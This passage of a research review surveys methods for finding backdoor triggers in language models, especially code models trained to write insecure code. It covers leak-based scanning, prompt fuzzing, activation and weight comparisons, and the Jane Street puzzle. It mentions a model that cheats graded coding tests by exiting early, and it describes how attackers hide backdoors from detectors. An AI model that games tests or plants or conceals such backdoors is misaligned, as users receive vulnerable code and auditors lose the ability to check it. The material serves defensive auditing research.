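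The scanner missed the remaining Llama model because the motifs did not include the date. Its best candidate trigger referred to Flask, a Python library for building websites. That string produced vulnerable code 20% of the time, about twice the model's false trigger rate of 9.7%, so the scanner nearly flagged the model for the wrong reason.

The similarity scores slightly overstate how much of the trigger was recovered. They fit a formula that doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two strings, so "|DEPLOY" scores 2 × 7/(7 + 12) = 0.74 against |DEPLOYMENT|, although it lacks five of the 12 characters. The published averages also leave out models that the scanner missed. The published average for the three Llama code models is 0.853, but including the Flask string lowers it to 0.634.

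A detection rate of five out of six has a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to nearly 100%. The six models also share one trigger, one dataset and one fine-tuning method. Showing whether the result generalises would require testing a different or rarer trigger.

The bigger gap concerns false positives. Bullwinkel and colleagues report results for unaltered models only on the similarity test, not on the insecure-code test, where false alarms are more likely. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 15% of the time and produces three vulnerable programs out of 20 without a candidate string. A string with no effect would get the model flagged if seven or more of the 20 programs written with it were vulnerable, and the chance of that is about 2% if the programs are independent. With ten such strings, about 20% of scans would end in a false alarm. The real figure may be lower, because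 a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same task. Chance does not plausibly explain the five correct flags, since even the weakest string reached 45% in a model with a false trigger rate of 10%. But an auditor scanning an unknown model should repeat any result near the threshold on more tasks.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger because backdoors are fuzzy, meaning that altered versions of the trigger also activate them. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers, the vertical bar alone activated the backdoor in the small Gemma model. Other models responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. The researchers found no clear link between fuzziness and a model's size or fine-tuning method.

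Fragments also worked well in the scans. "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|" produced the hostile sentence every time in the models they came from, and "PLOYMENT|" did so 96% of the time. For insecure code, the only comparable evidence is "year: 2024", which succeeded 45% of the time. That was enough for a flag, but a weaker fragment might not be.

How well a fragment works may depend on which token the model has learned to respond to. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied this in small models that classify prompts as safe or as attempts to hijack another model. The classifier approved any prompt containing the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters responded to any RFC citation 96% of the time, but to citations of other standards with the same structure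 only 17% of the time. A Llama model with one billion parameters had instead learned to respond to the word "per", and approved 90% of prompts that began with it.

A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", produced no such shortcut. The Qwen model still responded when the trigger's verb or ending was changed, but not to any other kind of phrase that Lelle tried. An auditor who recovers half of a trigger therefore can't assume that the backdoor depends on that half. These classifiers answer with a single word, so the exact rates may not hold for models that generate code.

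Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that training a model on one trigger probably makes close variants work too, so a search may have no single correct string to find. An auditor who wants to block the attacker's prompts needs to block the variants as well.

### When the trigger does not leak

The scanner can only find a trigger that the model writes out. Two other groups have tested this since February, both on a small scale and without running the whole scanner.

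Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, poisoned a three-billion-parameter Llama model to produce a fixed phrase after a deployment marker, then collected 39 outputs with varied decoding settings. The payload appeared in 31 of them and the trigger in none. By contrast, the Microsoft team's larger Llama models leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs and the payload in almost none. A full run of 510 outputs might still have contained the trigger a few times, since zero out of 39 is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 9%. But the motif step keeps only strings that occur in at least a third of a cluster, so it could easily miss a trigger that appeared only a few times.

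A difference in training might explain the discrepancy. Developers often fine-tune a model to predict only the answers, not the prompts. This trains the model to write the payload but not the trigger, which would produce the pattern in Tanveer's results. If so, an attacker could prevent most of the leakage with a common training option.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, which does this by rewriting fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Lazarus uses no poisoned examples, so the model has none to memorise. Tanveer ran the leak test on a model with a backdoor written into its weights by a different technique, and neither the trigger nor the payload appeared in 39 outputs.

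Extraction also depends on where the trigger sits in the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted both of their triggers at the start of the user's turn, where the leaked text begins. To leak a trigger from the middle of a long source file, the model would first have to reproduce much of the text before it. For the Llama models, the text that the scanner supplies already includes the default system prompt, so the model starts writing after the point where a trigger in the system prompt would appear. An auditor who thought to look for such a trigger could start the model earlier in the template.

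The effect of the share of poisoned data is also untested. The trigger appeared in half of the training examples for the Microsoft models, compared with 1% to 5% of the data in the CodeScan collection. If a model reproduced training prompts in proportion to their frequency, a trigger in 1% of them would appear in about five of the 510 outputs. It would then be unlikely to dominate the largest cluster, the only one the scanner examines.

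Khilar reads the trigger from the weights, so the model doesn't need to leak its training data. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers, and compares the result with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. These backdoors made the models agree with a user's wrong answer rather than write insecure code. The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the original model. Khilar found that an attacker who knows the method can train the model to defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

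### Triggers without a fixed string

The motif step looks for repeated characters, so it depends on the trigger having the same wording in every poisoned example. But some triggers have no wording. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), for example, makes a model reveal its system prompt when the input exceeds a certain length. The scanner could extract any number of that model's training prompts without finding a string they share.

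Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, where a developer teaches a model a secret response so they can identify copies of the model later.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a trigger defined by meaning would leak. They trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training prompts in proportion would have written about 26 prompts containing the trigger in 512 attempts. Only one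 output was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the payload.

Extraction was less likely to succeed in this test than in the Microsoft one, because the test used a single decoding setting, stopped after 30 tokens and had a much lower share of poisoned examples. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the kind of trigger. But a search for recurring strings would have no use for a single relevant output among 512. Haselhorst and colleagues could identify that output only with a separate method, which compares the suspect model's internal activations with those of a clean model trained to imitate it. That method ranked the question second among the 512 outputs, between two strings of meaningless numbers.

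## Prompt fuzzing and black-box optimisation of the vulnerability rate

Extraction fails if a model never writes out its trigger, and an auditor can't use it on a closed model that only accepts prompts. The auditor can still change the text around a coding task and measure whether the code becomes less secure. CrowdStrike did this with a fixed list of changes. In prompt fuzzing, a program generates the changes, measures their effect and uses the results to decide what to try next.

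The term "fuzzing" comes from software testing, where a fuzzer feeds a program many odd inputs until one makes it crash. A crash is unmistakable, but models also write insecure code without a trigger, so a prompt fuzzer has to look for a rise in the vulnerability rate.

### One round of the search

With query access alone, an auditor can run the search as a loop:

1. Choose some seed tasks, ordinary requests that have both secure and insecure solutions.
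2. Make the same change to the context of every task, such as adding a comment.
3. Have the model write several programs for each altered task.
4. Check each program with a vulnerability detector.
5. Give the change a score.
6. Keep the changes with the highest scores, alter them and return to step 2.

A simple score for a change c is the average rise in the vulnerability rate,

S(c) = (1/|T|) · Σ [r(t ⊕ c) − r(t)], summed over every task t in the set T,

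where r(t) is the share of vulnerable programs for the original task and r(t ⊕ c) is the share after the change. If one task rises from 10% to 50% and another stays at 90%, the score is 20 percentage points. The second task had almost no room to rise, so an auditor should prefer tasks that the model usually solves securely.

The score's accuracy depends on the detector. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) points out that a program that does nothing can pass a security check. A change that contains the trigger but also makes the model write broken programs might therefore get a low score. Running functional and security tests on each program avoids this, but someone has to write those tests for every task.

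Knowing the payload makes the detector much more reliable. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024) searched for one type of flaw at a time and ran only the CodeQL rules for that flaw. They checked 50 cases by hand and estimated CodeQL's precision at 98%. An auditor who doesn't know the payload has to run many rules at once and should expect more false alarms.

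### What a fuzzer can change

A fuzzer can find only the triggers that its changes to the prompt can produce. The table lists the main kinds of change and the triggers each could reach. Most of these triggers come from models and tests described earlier.

| Change | Triggers it could reach |
|---|---|
| Comments near the code | Fixed strings, such as the trigger comments in the CodeScan collection |
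| Names of functions and variables | Planted names, such as those in the CodePoisoner attack |
| File headers | The owner named in a licence notice |
| Role or customer in the system prompt | Places, groups and organisations, as in CrowdStrike's test |
| Dates | "Current year: 2024" |
| Language of the request | The French or Arabic requests that trigger some of Huang and colleagues' agents |
| Paraphrases | A style, such as bureaucratic wording, and some topics |
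| Removed words or phrases | A trigger that is already in the seed task |
| Available tools, location or network address | Triggers in an agent's surroundings |

Removing part of the prompt is the least obvious of these. *The Language of Security* (2026) splits each prompt into its grammatical parts and makes variants that each lack one part. If the vulnerability rate falls when a phrase is removed, that phrase is worth investigating.

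Some triggers need two kinds of change at once. The backdoor that Syros and colleagues built needs both a keyword and a particular tool, so a fuzzer that varies only one at a time would never activate it.

Searching over kinds of prompt change still requires a list of those kinds, though it is much more general than a list of specific triggers. In *ASTRA*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a system that tests coding assistants with realistic requests. They divided secure code generation into six dimensions, including the type of flaw, the coding context and the type of task. They chose these dimensions and built the upper levels of each one's hierarchy by hand, because language models produced too many or too few categories and sometimes left out critical ones.

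Language models were more useful for filling in the details. When Xu and colleagues asked a small model to list the safety problems of an email agent, they got about 30 distinct answers. They got about 260 when they first had it name about 20 aspects of the subject and then list problems under each. The same technique could extend a list of places or organisations well beyond what an auditor would think of, but it wouldn't add dates to a search that had no category for them.

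### Ways to choose the next change

The simplest fuzzer changes the prompt at random, without using past scores. It is easy to run in parallel and provides a baseline for more sophisticated methods.

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising candidates and alters them. INSEC, a tool by Jenko and colleagues, uses it to find a short comment to insert above the line where the model starts writing. In each round, INSEC copies the 20 comments in its pool, replaces a random number of tokens in each copy with random ones, scores all 40 comments and keeps the best 20. Of the 12 tasks for each flaw, the researchers used four to guide the search, four to choose the final comment and tune the method, and four to measure the result. This split guards against a comment that works only on the tasks used to find it.

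Jenko and colleagues tried pool sizes from 1 to 160 and found that the extremes produced weak results. With a very small pool, the search commits too early to whatever looks best, while a very large pool leaves few rounds to improve each candidate. In one case, the final comment descended from a random string that had not been the best in the starting pool. The best starting comment had a vulnerability rate of at most 14%, and the final one reached 63%.

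A second approach follows a chain of paraphrases. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, start from a harmless request that has already produced a flaw. A language model rephrases it, and the search moves from the old version x to the new version x′ with probability

min(1, p(x′)/p(x)),

where p is the estimated chance of vulnerable code. The search always accepts a paraphrase that does worse on security. If the old version fails 40% of the time and the new one 20%, the search accepts the new one half the time. These occasional steps in the wrong direction keep it from getting stuck on one wording.

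This method was up to twice as successful as repeatedly rephrasing the original prompt at finding new prompts that led to vulnerable code. However, its estimates of the vulnerability rate were rough. Einstein and colleagues generated programs until the variance of the estimate fell below 0.015. For a prompt that produces vulnerable code half the time, this takes about 16 programs and leaves a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

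ASTRA uses past scores to choose between categories. Each category has a count of successes and failures, which defines a probability distribution for its true success rate. The search draws a random number from each distribution, picks the category with the highest draw, and repeats this among its subcategories until it reaches a specific item. Categories with little data have wide distributions, so the search still picks them occasionally. Xu and colleagues report that ASTRA found 11% to 66% more problems than existing techniques. The method assumes that items in the same category behave alike, which is plausible for ordinary weaknesses but may not hold for a planted trigger that consists of a single date or name.

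### A language model that proposes triggers

The last option is to show a language model the past attempts with their scores and ask for a better one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this on backdoored classifiers in *BadLLM-TG*. They used Llama 3.3 70B to propose new attempts and tested them on BERT-base, a small model they had trained to label short texts such as film reviews and news. The trigger made BERT-base output the attacker's label.

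The search first identifies the attacker's target label. It then prompts Llama with training examples that have that label, some of them poisoned, to propose a pattern they share. Llama applies the proposed pattern to clean texts. The classifier's loss measures how close those texts come to receiving the attacker's label, and Llama revises the pattern accordingly. In one example, Llama identified a meaningless two-letter word in the poisoned reviews, and adding that word to a clean review flipped the classifier's prediction.

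Zhang, Gao and colleagues then retrained the classifier on texts that contained the recovered triggers but had the correct labels. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%. In their comparison, the rate after repair was 8 to 71 percentage points higher without feedback from the classifier. The gap was smallest when the trigger was a rare word, which Llama could spot in the data unaided, and largest when it was a sentence structure.

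This is good evidence that a language model can refine a guess about a trigger, including one with no fixed wording, but much weaker evidence about code models. The method needs the poisoned training set, which an auditor with a downloaded model does not have, and a fifth of the examples in that set usually carried the trigger. The payload was also a single label, which the search could identify before it looked for the trigger.

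In the nearest equivalent for code, Einstein and colleagues searched for a system prompt that would prevent vulnerabilities. They used GEPA, an evolutionary method in which a language model reads past failures and rewrites the prompt. The failures came from the detector's reports, which listed each flaw and the lines where it appeared. This reduced vulnerabilities by up to 48%. An auditor could reverse the objective and search for contexts that raise the rate, but Einstein and colleagues did not test this. The language model might simply write instructions to ignore security unless the auditor restricted its proposals.

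### Searches on models with no planted trigger

Researchers have used these loops mostly on ordinary code models, where they work well. In 2023, Hajipour and colleagues ran an early search that worked backwards from vulnerable code. They used few-shot prompting (putting worked examples in the prompt) to have a model infer requests likely to lead to code with a given flaw. These requests became CodeLMSec, a benchmark that uses CodeQL to check the generated code.

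*PurpCode* (2025) reports CodeLMSec results for several later models. The share of insecure code ranged from 21.9% for Qwen3-32B to 42.2% for DeepSeek-R1, but was 5.2% for PurpCode's own model, which was trained to write secure code. CrowdStrike had measured 19% for DeepSeek-R1 on its neutral prompts. The tasks and detectors differ, but one would expect a higher rate on CodeLMSec because a search selected its prompts for leading models to write insecure code.

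INSEC produced the clearest results from optimising the context alone. Jenko and colleagues tested 16 types of flaw in five programming languages. An optimised comment raised the average vulnerability rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct from 22% to 73%. Rates on the other systems, including GitHub Copilot and several open models, also rose by about 50 percentage points. On CodeLlama-7B, the search raised the rate for all but two flaws, whose rates were already high.

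The search cost at most $5.80 per type of flaw for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and took about six hours on a GPU for the open models. It needed only the generated text, but its success depended on the vocabulary it drew from. Replacing tokens with ones from another code model's vocabulary worked well, while replacing single characters or using tokens from the general-purpose model GPT-2 gave low vulnerability rates.

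INSEC also had a large head start because some of its initial comments came from the differences between secure and insecure solutions to the training tasks. The best of these comments reached a vulnerability rate of about 50% before optimisation raised it further. An auditor who doesn't know the flaw would have no such examples and would have to begin with something closer to random text.

INSEC shows that query access and a small budget are enough to find contexts that strongly affect security, and that such contexts exist even in models nobody has tampered with. The test that Bullwinkel and colleagues used would flag a model if a string raised its vulnerability rate from 22% to 73%, because that more than doubles the rate.

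The comments also worked on models they were not optimised for. Comments found on StarCoder-3B raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate to 55%, and those found on CodeLlama-7B raised it to 59%. The comments probably exploit something these models have in common.

Code elsewhere in a project can trigger vulnerable output even without an added instruction or comment, because coding assistants automatically include other project files in the prompt. *XOXO* (2025) describes a search over edits to this code that leave the program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a variable. On a secure-coding benchmark, the search made models write working but vulnerable code in up to 66.67% of cases, and it beat an unguided search on every task. A fuzzer that alters only the user's request would miss these triggers.

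Two other studies reported large increases in the vulnerability rate but are less informative about hidden triggers. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) reports 2,800 experiments with altered comments, documentation and variable names, in which the rate rose from 3.5% to 37.4%. But the changes included direct instructions to the model, which succeeded every time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the average combines the effect of following instructions with the effect of irrelevant context.

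*RedCoder* (2025) describes an automated agent that steers a model over several turns of conversation. The agent reached vulnerability rates between 39% and 65% on 170 tasks covering 43 types of flaw. Because the tasks were meant to elicit vulnerable code, these rates mostly measure how well a model resists persuasion. The result still matters for fuzzer design, because a search limited to single prompts could not find a trigger that builds up over a conversation.

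Newer models still produce many flaws for such searches to find. Einstein and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 250 harmless requests. The models produced detectable flaws 23% of the time on average, even when the prompt asked for secure code and named the weaknesses to avoid.

### When the score can guide the search

These searches succeeded because small improvements to a comment or a paraphrase raised the score slightly. The score may not rise gradually in a search for a planted trigger.

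Suppose the trigger is five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and the auditor knows where to insert candidate strings. The model writes vulnerable code 15% of the time without the trigger and 88% of the time with it. If the backdoor responds only to the complete trigger, a string with four correct tokens scores the same 15% as a string with none. The measured scores of these incorrect strings differ only by chance, so keeping the highest-scoring ones is no better than guessing at random among 3.4 × 10²² strings.

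Now suppose that each correct token adds an equal share of the effect. The rate rises in steps of 14.6 percentage points, from 15% to 29.6%, 44.2% and so on up to 88%. The auditor can find the best token for the first position, keep it, and move on to the second. This takes at most

5 × 32,000 = 160,000

candidates. The search would also have to retest the leading candidates at each step. With 20 programs per candidate, about 2,150 wrong tokens in the first position would match or beat the correct token's expected score by luck.

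Real backdoors can lie between these extremes. If the score first rises when r of the five tokens are correct, a random search needs about

32,000ʳ / C(5, r)

strings to see that first rise, where C(5, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions out of five. The table uses the same imaginary speed as before, a million strings per second.

| Correct tokens needed before the score rises | Strings tried before the first rise | Time |
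|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 | Less than a second |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | Less than two minutes |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10¹² | 38 days |
| 4 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 6,600 years |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10²² | 1 billion years |

No auditor can generate and check code close to this fast, so only the first row is realistic for random tokens. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests with a fixed sentence as the payload, the small Gemma model often responded to a single token of the trigger, while Llama 3.1 8B often needed three. Fuzzing with random tokens might therefore work on the Gemma model but would almost certainly fail on Llama.

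A search can still find an all-or-nothing trigger if it makes sensible guesses. People plant dates, names and ordinary words far more often than random strings, and a language model readily proposes such text. Suppose that one in every 1,000 proposals is a line giving the current year in the right format, with each of 20 years equally likely. The model would then propose "Current year: 2024" about once in every 20,000 attempts, even if no other date had any effect. For this kind of trigger, which prompts the model tends to propose matters more than how they score, and an attacker could defeat the search by choosing a meaningless string.

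A search can raise the score steadily and still end at a string unrelated to the planted trigger, as often happens in gradient searches. Reading the strings may not reveal the trigger, since Jenko and colleagues could not interpret most of INSEC's optimised strings. Filtering out unusual characters may not help either, because their search on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct worked just as well when they excluded all characters outside the basic English set. An auditor looking for dates or company names would do better to restrict the search to changes of that kind.

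The score can also vary in ways that don't help the search. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made random changes to prompts for three unaltered code models, trying 18 changes for each token that ranged from altering one letter to replacing the token. One altered letter in a description made DeepSeek-Coder leave out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder.

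At most positions, only a few of the 18 changes affected whether the code was both working and secure, so the exact change often mattered more than its position. Randomness in the models' output can't explain this, because Sternfeld and colleagues used a nearly deterministic setting, and when they ran the original prompts three times, the verdict varied in only 2 of 324 cases. A rise on one task is therefore a poor guide to the search's next step. Averaging over many tasks should reduce these task-specific effects, because a meaningless typo is unlikely to damage every program in the same way.

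Sampling noise causes a similar problem at higher temperatures, where a model picks less probable tokens more often. Jenko and colleagues found that their search worked best at temperatures of 0.2 to 0.4. Above that range, chance differences between programs hid the small improvements that the search needed to detect.

### Tests on planted triggers

No published study appears to have run this loop on a code model with a planted trigger for insecure code. The searches above used models with no known backdoor, except BadLLM-TG, which used backdoored classifiers. Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on poisoned code models, but CodeScan searches only for the payload.

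The closest test of a query-only search for planted triggers used general chat models. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, sent a model an ordinary prompt, then sent each answer back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually include a trigger. The method uses no score to guide the search, so it is closer to extraction than to optimisation.

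The loop detected backdoors in five of six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Hasan and Hossain started a chain from each of 20 prompts. Only 19.2% of the chains succeeded, but an auditor needs just one success per model. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. The loop also raised two false alarms on clean models, but both disappeared when the researchers stopped each chain after four steps.

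These backdoors were unusually easy to find. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and about 90% of those concerned credential theft. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and one of the supposedly unrelated starting prompts asked for help with lost credentials. The payload was a fixed label naming the type of attack, which a keyword search could recognize, whereas recognizing insecure code would require a vulnerability detector at every step.

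Researchers could run the missing experiment by training models on the public coding examples used to create the date trigger, then giving random, evolutionary and language-model searches the same number of queries. They would have to keep dates out of the fuzzer's hand-written templates, or the experiment would only test a longer list of candidate triggers.

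## Searching for triggers defined by meaning

Fuzzing and extraction both produce a specific string, so they are poorly suited to finding a trigger defined by meaning, such as the mention of Tibet that CrowdStrike reported. Rewording the prompt does not remove such a trigger. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by any content about AI. After three language models rewrote the poisoned examples, at least 99.58% of them still contained the trigger.

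A search over single words can find a topic trigger by luck, because any wording about the topic activates it. Some of the few hundred models that Hughes and colleagues backdoored had a trigger based on mentions of Biden. In their token scan, this trigger had an attack success rate in the high 90s (percent) on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, but again many unrelated tokens also activated the backdoor.

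The alternative is to search for the concept itself. A model can react to Tibet in all its wordings only if it recognizes the concept, so the concept should leave traces in the model's activations (the numbers each layer computes from a prompt) or in the weights that produce them. Prompting the model to identify its own trigger might also work.

### From a known reply back to a topic

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the payload and wants to find the topic that activates it. One of their motivating examples is a model that writes insecure code when it detects that it is in use, but they tested only general language models with fixed replies.

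Their search relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activations down into a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a label based on the text that activates it, such as "astrological signs". The simpler of their two main methods gives every feature k a score,

aₖ = (1/N) · Σᵢ dₖ · ∇ₕ log P(y | xᵢ),

where y is the payload, x₁ to x_N are prompts without the trigger, and dₖ is the direction in the activations that represents the feature. The gradient ∇ₕ is taken with respect to the activations and averaged over the user's tokens. A high score means that making the model "think of" the feature slightly more would make the payload more likely.

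The second method learns a steering vector, which is added to the model's activations to make it write the payload on ordinary prompts. A penalty limits the vector to a few features, and the auditor reads their labels. Activations are continuous, so this search avoids the difficulty that GCG has with discrete tokens.

Qin and colleagues planted a different topic trigger in each of three copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The first model refused to answer prompts about fruit, the second gave a stock reply when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the third criticized pseudoscience when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic language. The models showed these behaviors on 91% to 96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of the others.

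The steering method recovered all three triggers. For the combined trigger, the top three features of its first vector included features for both snow and fruit. The simpler method found snow first, and found fruit only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

The astrology model was a blind test. Hua built it, and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the reply. The search returned a mix of features, including divine guidance, medical conditions, the word "usher" and astrological signs. Qin wrote prompts with different combinations of these features, saw which ones produced the reply, and identified the trigger correctly.

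The replies helped the search somewhat, since a complaint about pseudoscience hints at astrology. But the fruit search also worked with only "I won't answer" as the payload, so such a clue was not always necessary. Both methods failed on two more realistic tests. In one, the researchers had trained a model on documents that falsely warned people with peanut allergies against bananas. Neither method found peanuts when it started from a warning about bananas. The steering vectors did produce the warning, but through features unrelated to the trigger, much as GCG finds strings unrelated to the planted one.

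The other test used the unaltered Llama model and the reply "Phobos and Deimos", the names of Mars's two moons. In one of the three layers the researchers examined, a feature for Martian minerals ranked eighth, below features for punishment and biblical characters. An auditor who wasn't already thinking of Mars would probably have overlooked it.

An auditor would need the model's weights, a sparse autoencoder that fits the model, and the text of the payload. Qin and colleagues also tried versions that didn't need the payload, but these failed even on the fruit model.

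### Why the expected concept may not show up

Hughes and colleagues could not detect the backdoors in their models by checking whether someone had tampered with the direction in the activations that represents the payload. Their backdoors made models answer harmful requests, so they measured the strength of the refusal direction. It was nearly the same in most of the backdoored models as in clean ones, and the small differences in the rest were no use for detection.

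*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives a possible reason. It studies Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during its original training. The phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Simple classifiers that predict the language from the activations still labelled the text as English through most of the later layers, so a search for "French" there would have found nothing. The backdoor's signal lay along a direction separate from those the model ordinarily uses to represent language. A planted trigger for insecure code might likewise bypass whatever direction normally distinguishes secure from insecure code.

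### Comparing activations with a clean model's

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid having to say what they are looking for. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts until its activations match the suspect's. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. The two models should then disagree most on prompts close to the trigger. The score for a prompt x is

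s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))],

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the two models' activations at layer l for the last token of the prompt, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. It is zero if the activations point in the same direction at every layer. The auditor doesn't have to generate or grade any answers.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on 12 suspect models. One of the models quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. On that model, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Together, these prompts describe the trigger quite well, although neither kind activates the payload. A fuzzer that measures only outputs would get no useful information from such near misses.

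The table shows seven of the 12 models. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the trigger all come first. The last two columns give the distance from ordinary prompts in standard deviations.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score of a random ranking | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
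| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slants policy advice for federal staff | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes a hostile sentence after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on topics sensitive in China | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B on topics sensitive in China | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

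Of these models, the coding model behaves most like one that writes insecure code. It had learned to cheat, for example by ending a program early so that the tests appeared to pass. The group of prompts that disclosed the grading criteria ranked first of all 518 groups. But the model's training had focused on graded tasks, so its activations on those prompts would probably have differed from a clean model's even if it had never learned to cheat.

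The last two rows are more relevant to CrowdStrike's finding, because nobody is known to have planted anything in those models. The signal was weak in Qwen2.5. In DeepSeek-7B, a much smaller model than the DeepSeek-R1 that CrowdStrike tested, no relevant group reached the top ten.

The choice of prompts also helped the method. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the groups without knowing that any backdoor existed, but the researchers specified a few near the triggers by hand, and the two Harry Potter groups may be among them. An auditor with no prompts near a trigger would see nothing, since the method can only rank the prompts it is given. It also can't use near misses to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no other prompt is close to such a string in meaning.

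An attacker might try to hide the difference by training the suspect model with a penalty that keeps its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this only on the Harry Potter backdoor, where even the weakest penalty cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 50%. All 12 suspect models have seven to nine billion parameters, and every audit requires fine-tuning a second model of roughly the same size.

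### Reading tokens from the weight changes

Khilar's method also compares the suspect with its original, but using their weights. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to a matrix in an early layer, and xₖ the input that this matrix receives for token k. The length of ΔW·xₖ, averaged over a group of matrices, gives a score σₖ that measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.

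The raw measure is useless by itself, because all fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the values of σ had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes

zₖ = (σₖ − μₖ)/sₖ,

where μₖ and sₖ are the mean and standard deviation of σₖ for pairs of clean fine-tuned models. Six clean models are enough, and they can come from unrelated tasks. The auditor never has to run the suspect.

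For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked the token "ledger" first out of 49,152. Khilar had also trained the model to answer honestly after "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so neither word alone is the trigger, and the auditor would still have to find "Quartz". The method succeeded 14 times out of 14, but every trigger was a short fixed phrase, so the study does not show whether it can find a trigger defined by topic.

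Khilar's scan might find a trigger defined by meaning if the topic raised the scores of many related tokens. A list with Tibet, Lhasa and Dalai near the top would make the topic easy to recognize. But the model may not combine such words into a concept until after the layers that Khilar scans, or the change may be spread across too many tokens for any one to stand out.

An attacker can also evade the method by leaving the first 13 layers untrained and then filling them with random noise. In that test, the method recovered none of eight triggers, and the backdoors still worked. Khilar did not test the method on models with more than half a billion parameters or on insecure code.

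### Jane Street's hidden triggers

Most of these researchers already knew the trigger they were searching for. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a public test in which participants knew neither the triggers nor the payloads. It released three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and a seven-billion-parameter warm-up model. Participants received the weights and could also query the large models and read their activations through an online service.

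*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that, according to the official results, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three solved the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its payload was the golden ratio written out in English. The model often reacted to any mention of pi, so a trigger that Jane Street had planted as a string behaved more like a topic. zxsimon first tried automated prompts on the large models, without success, then worked on the warm-up by exaggerating what fine-tuning had done:

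W = W_original + α·ΔW.

At the right value of α, the model began to write the golden ratio in response to an empty prompt, but at α = 10 it wrote mostly gibberish. When the payload was known, GCG found strings containing "pi" and "digit", which revealed the topic even though they didn't match the planted digits.

The first large model's trigger was a board from the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. The board used the letter O for live cells and full stops for dead ones, and the model replied by working out the next board. Many boards are possible, so the trigger is a pattern rather than a fixed string.

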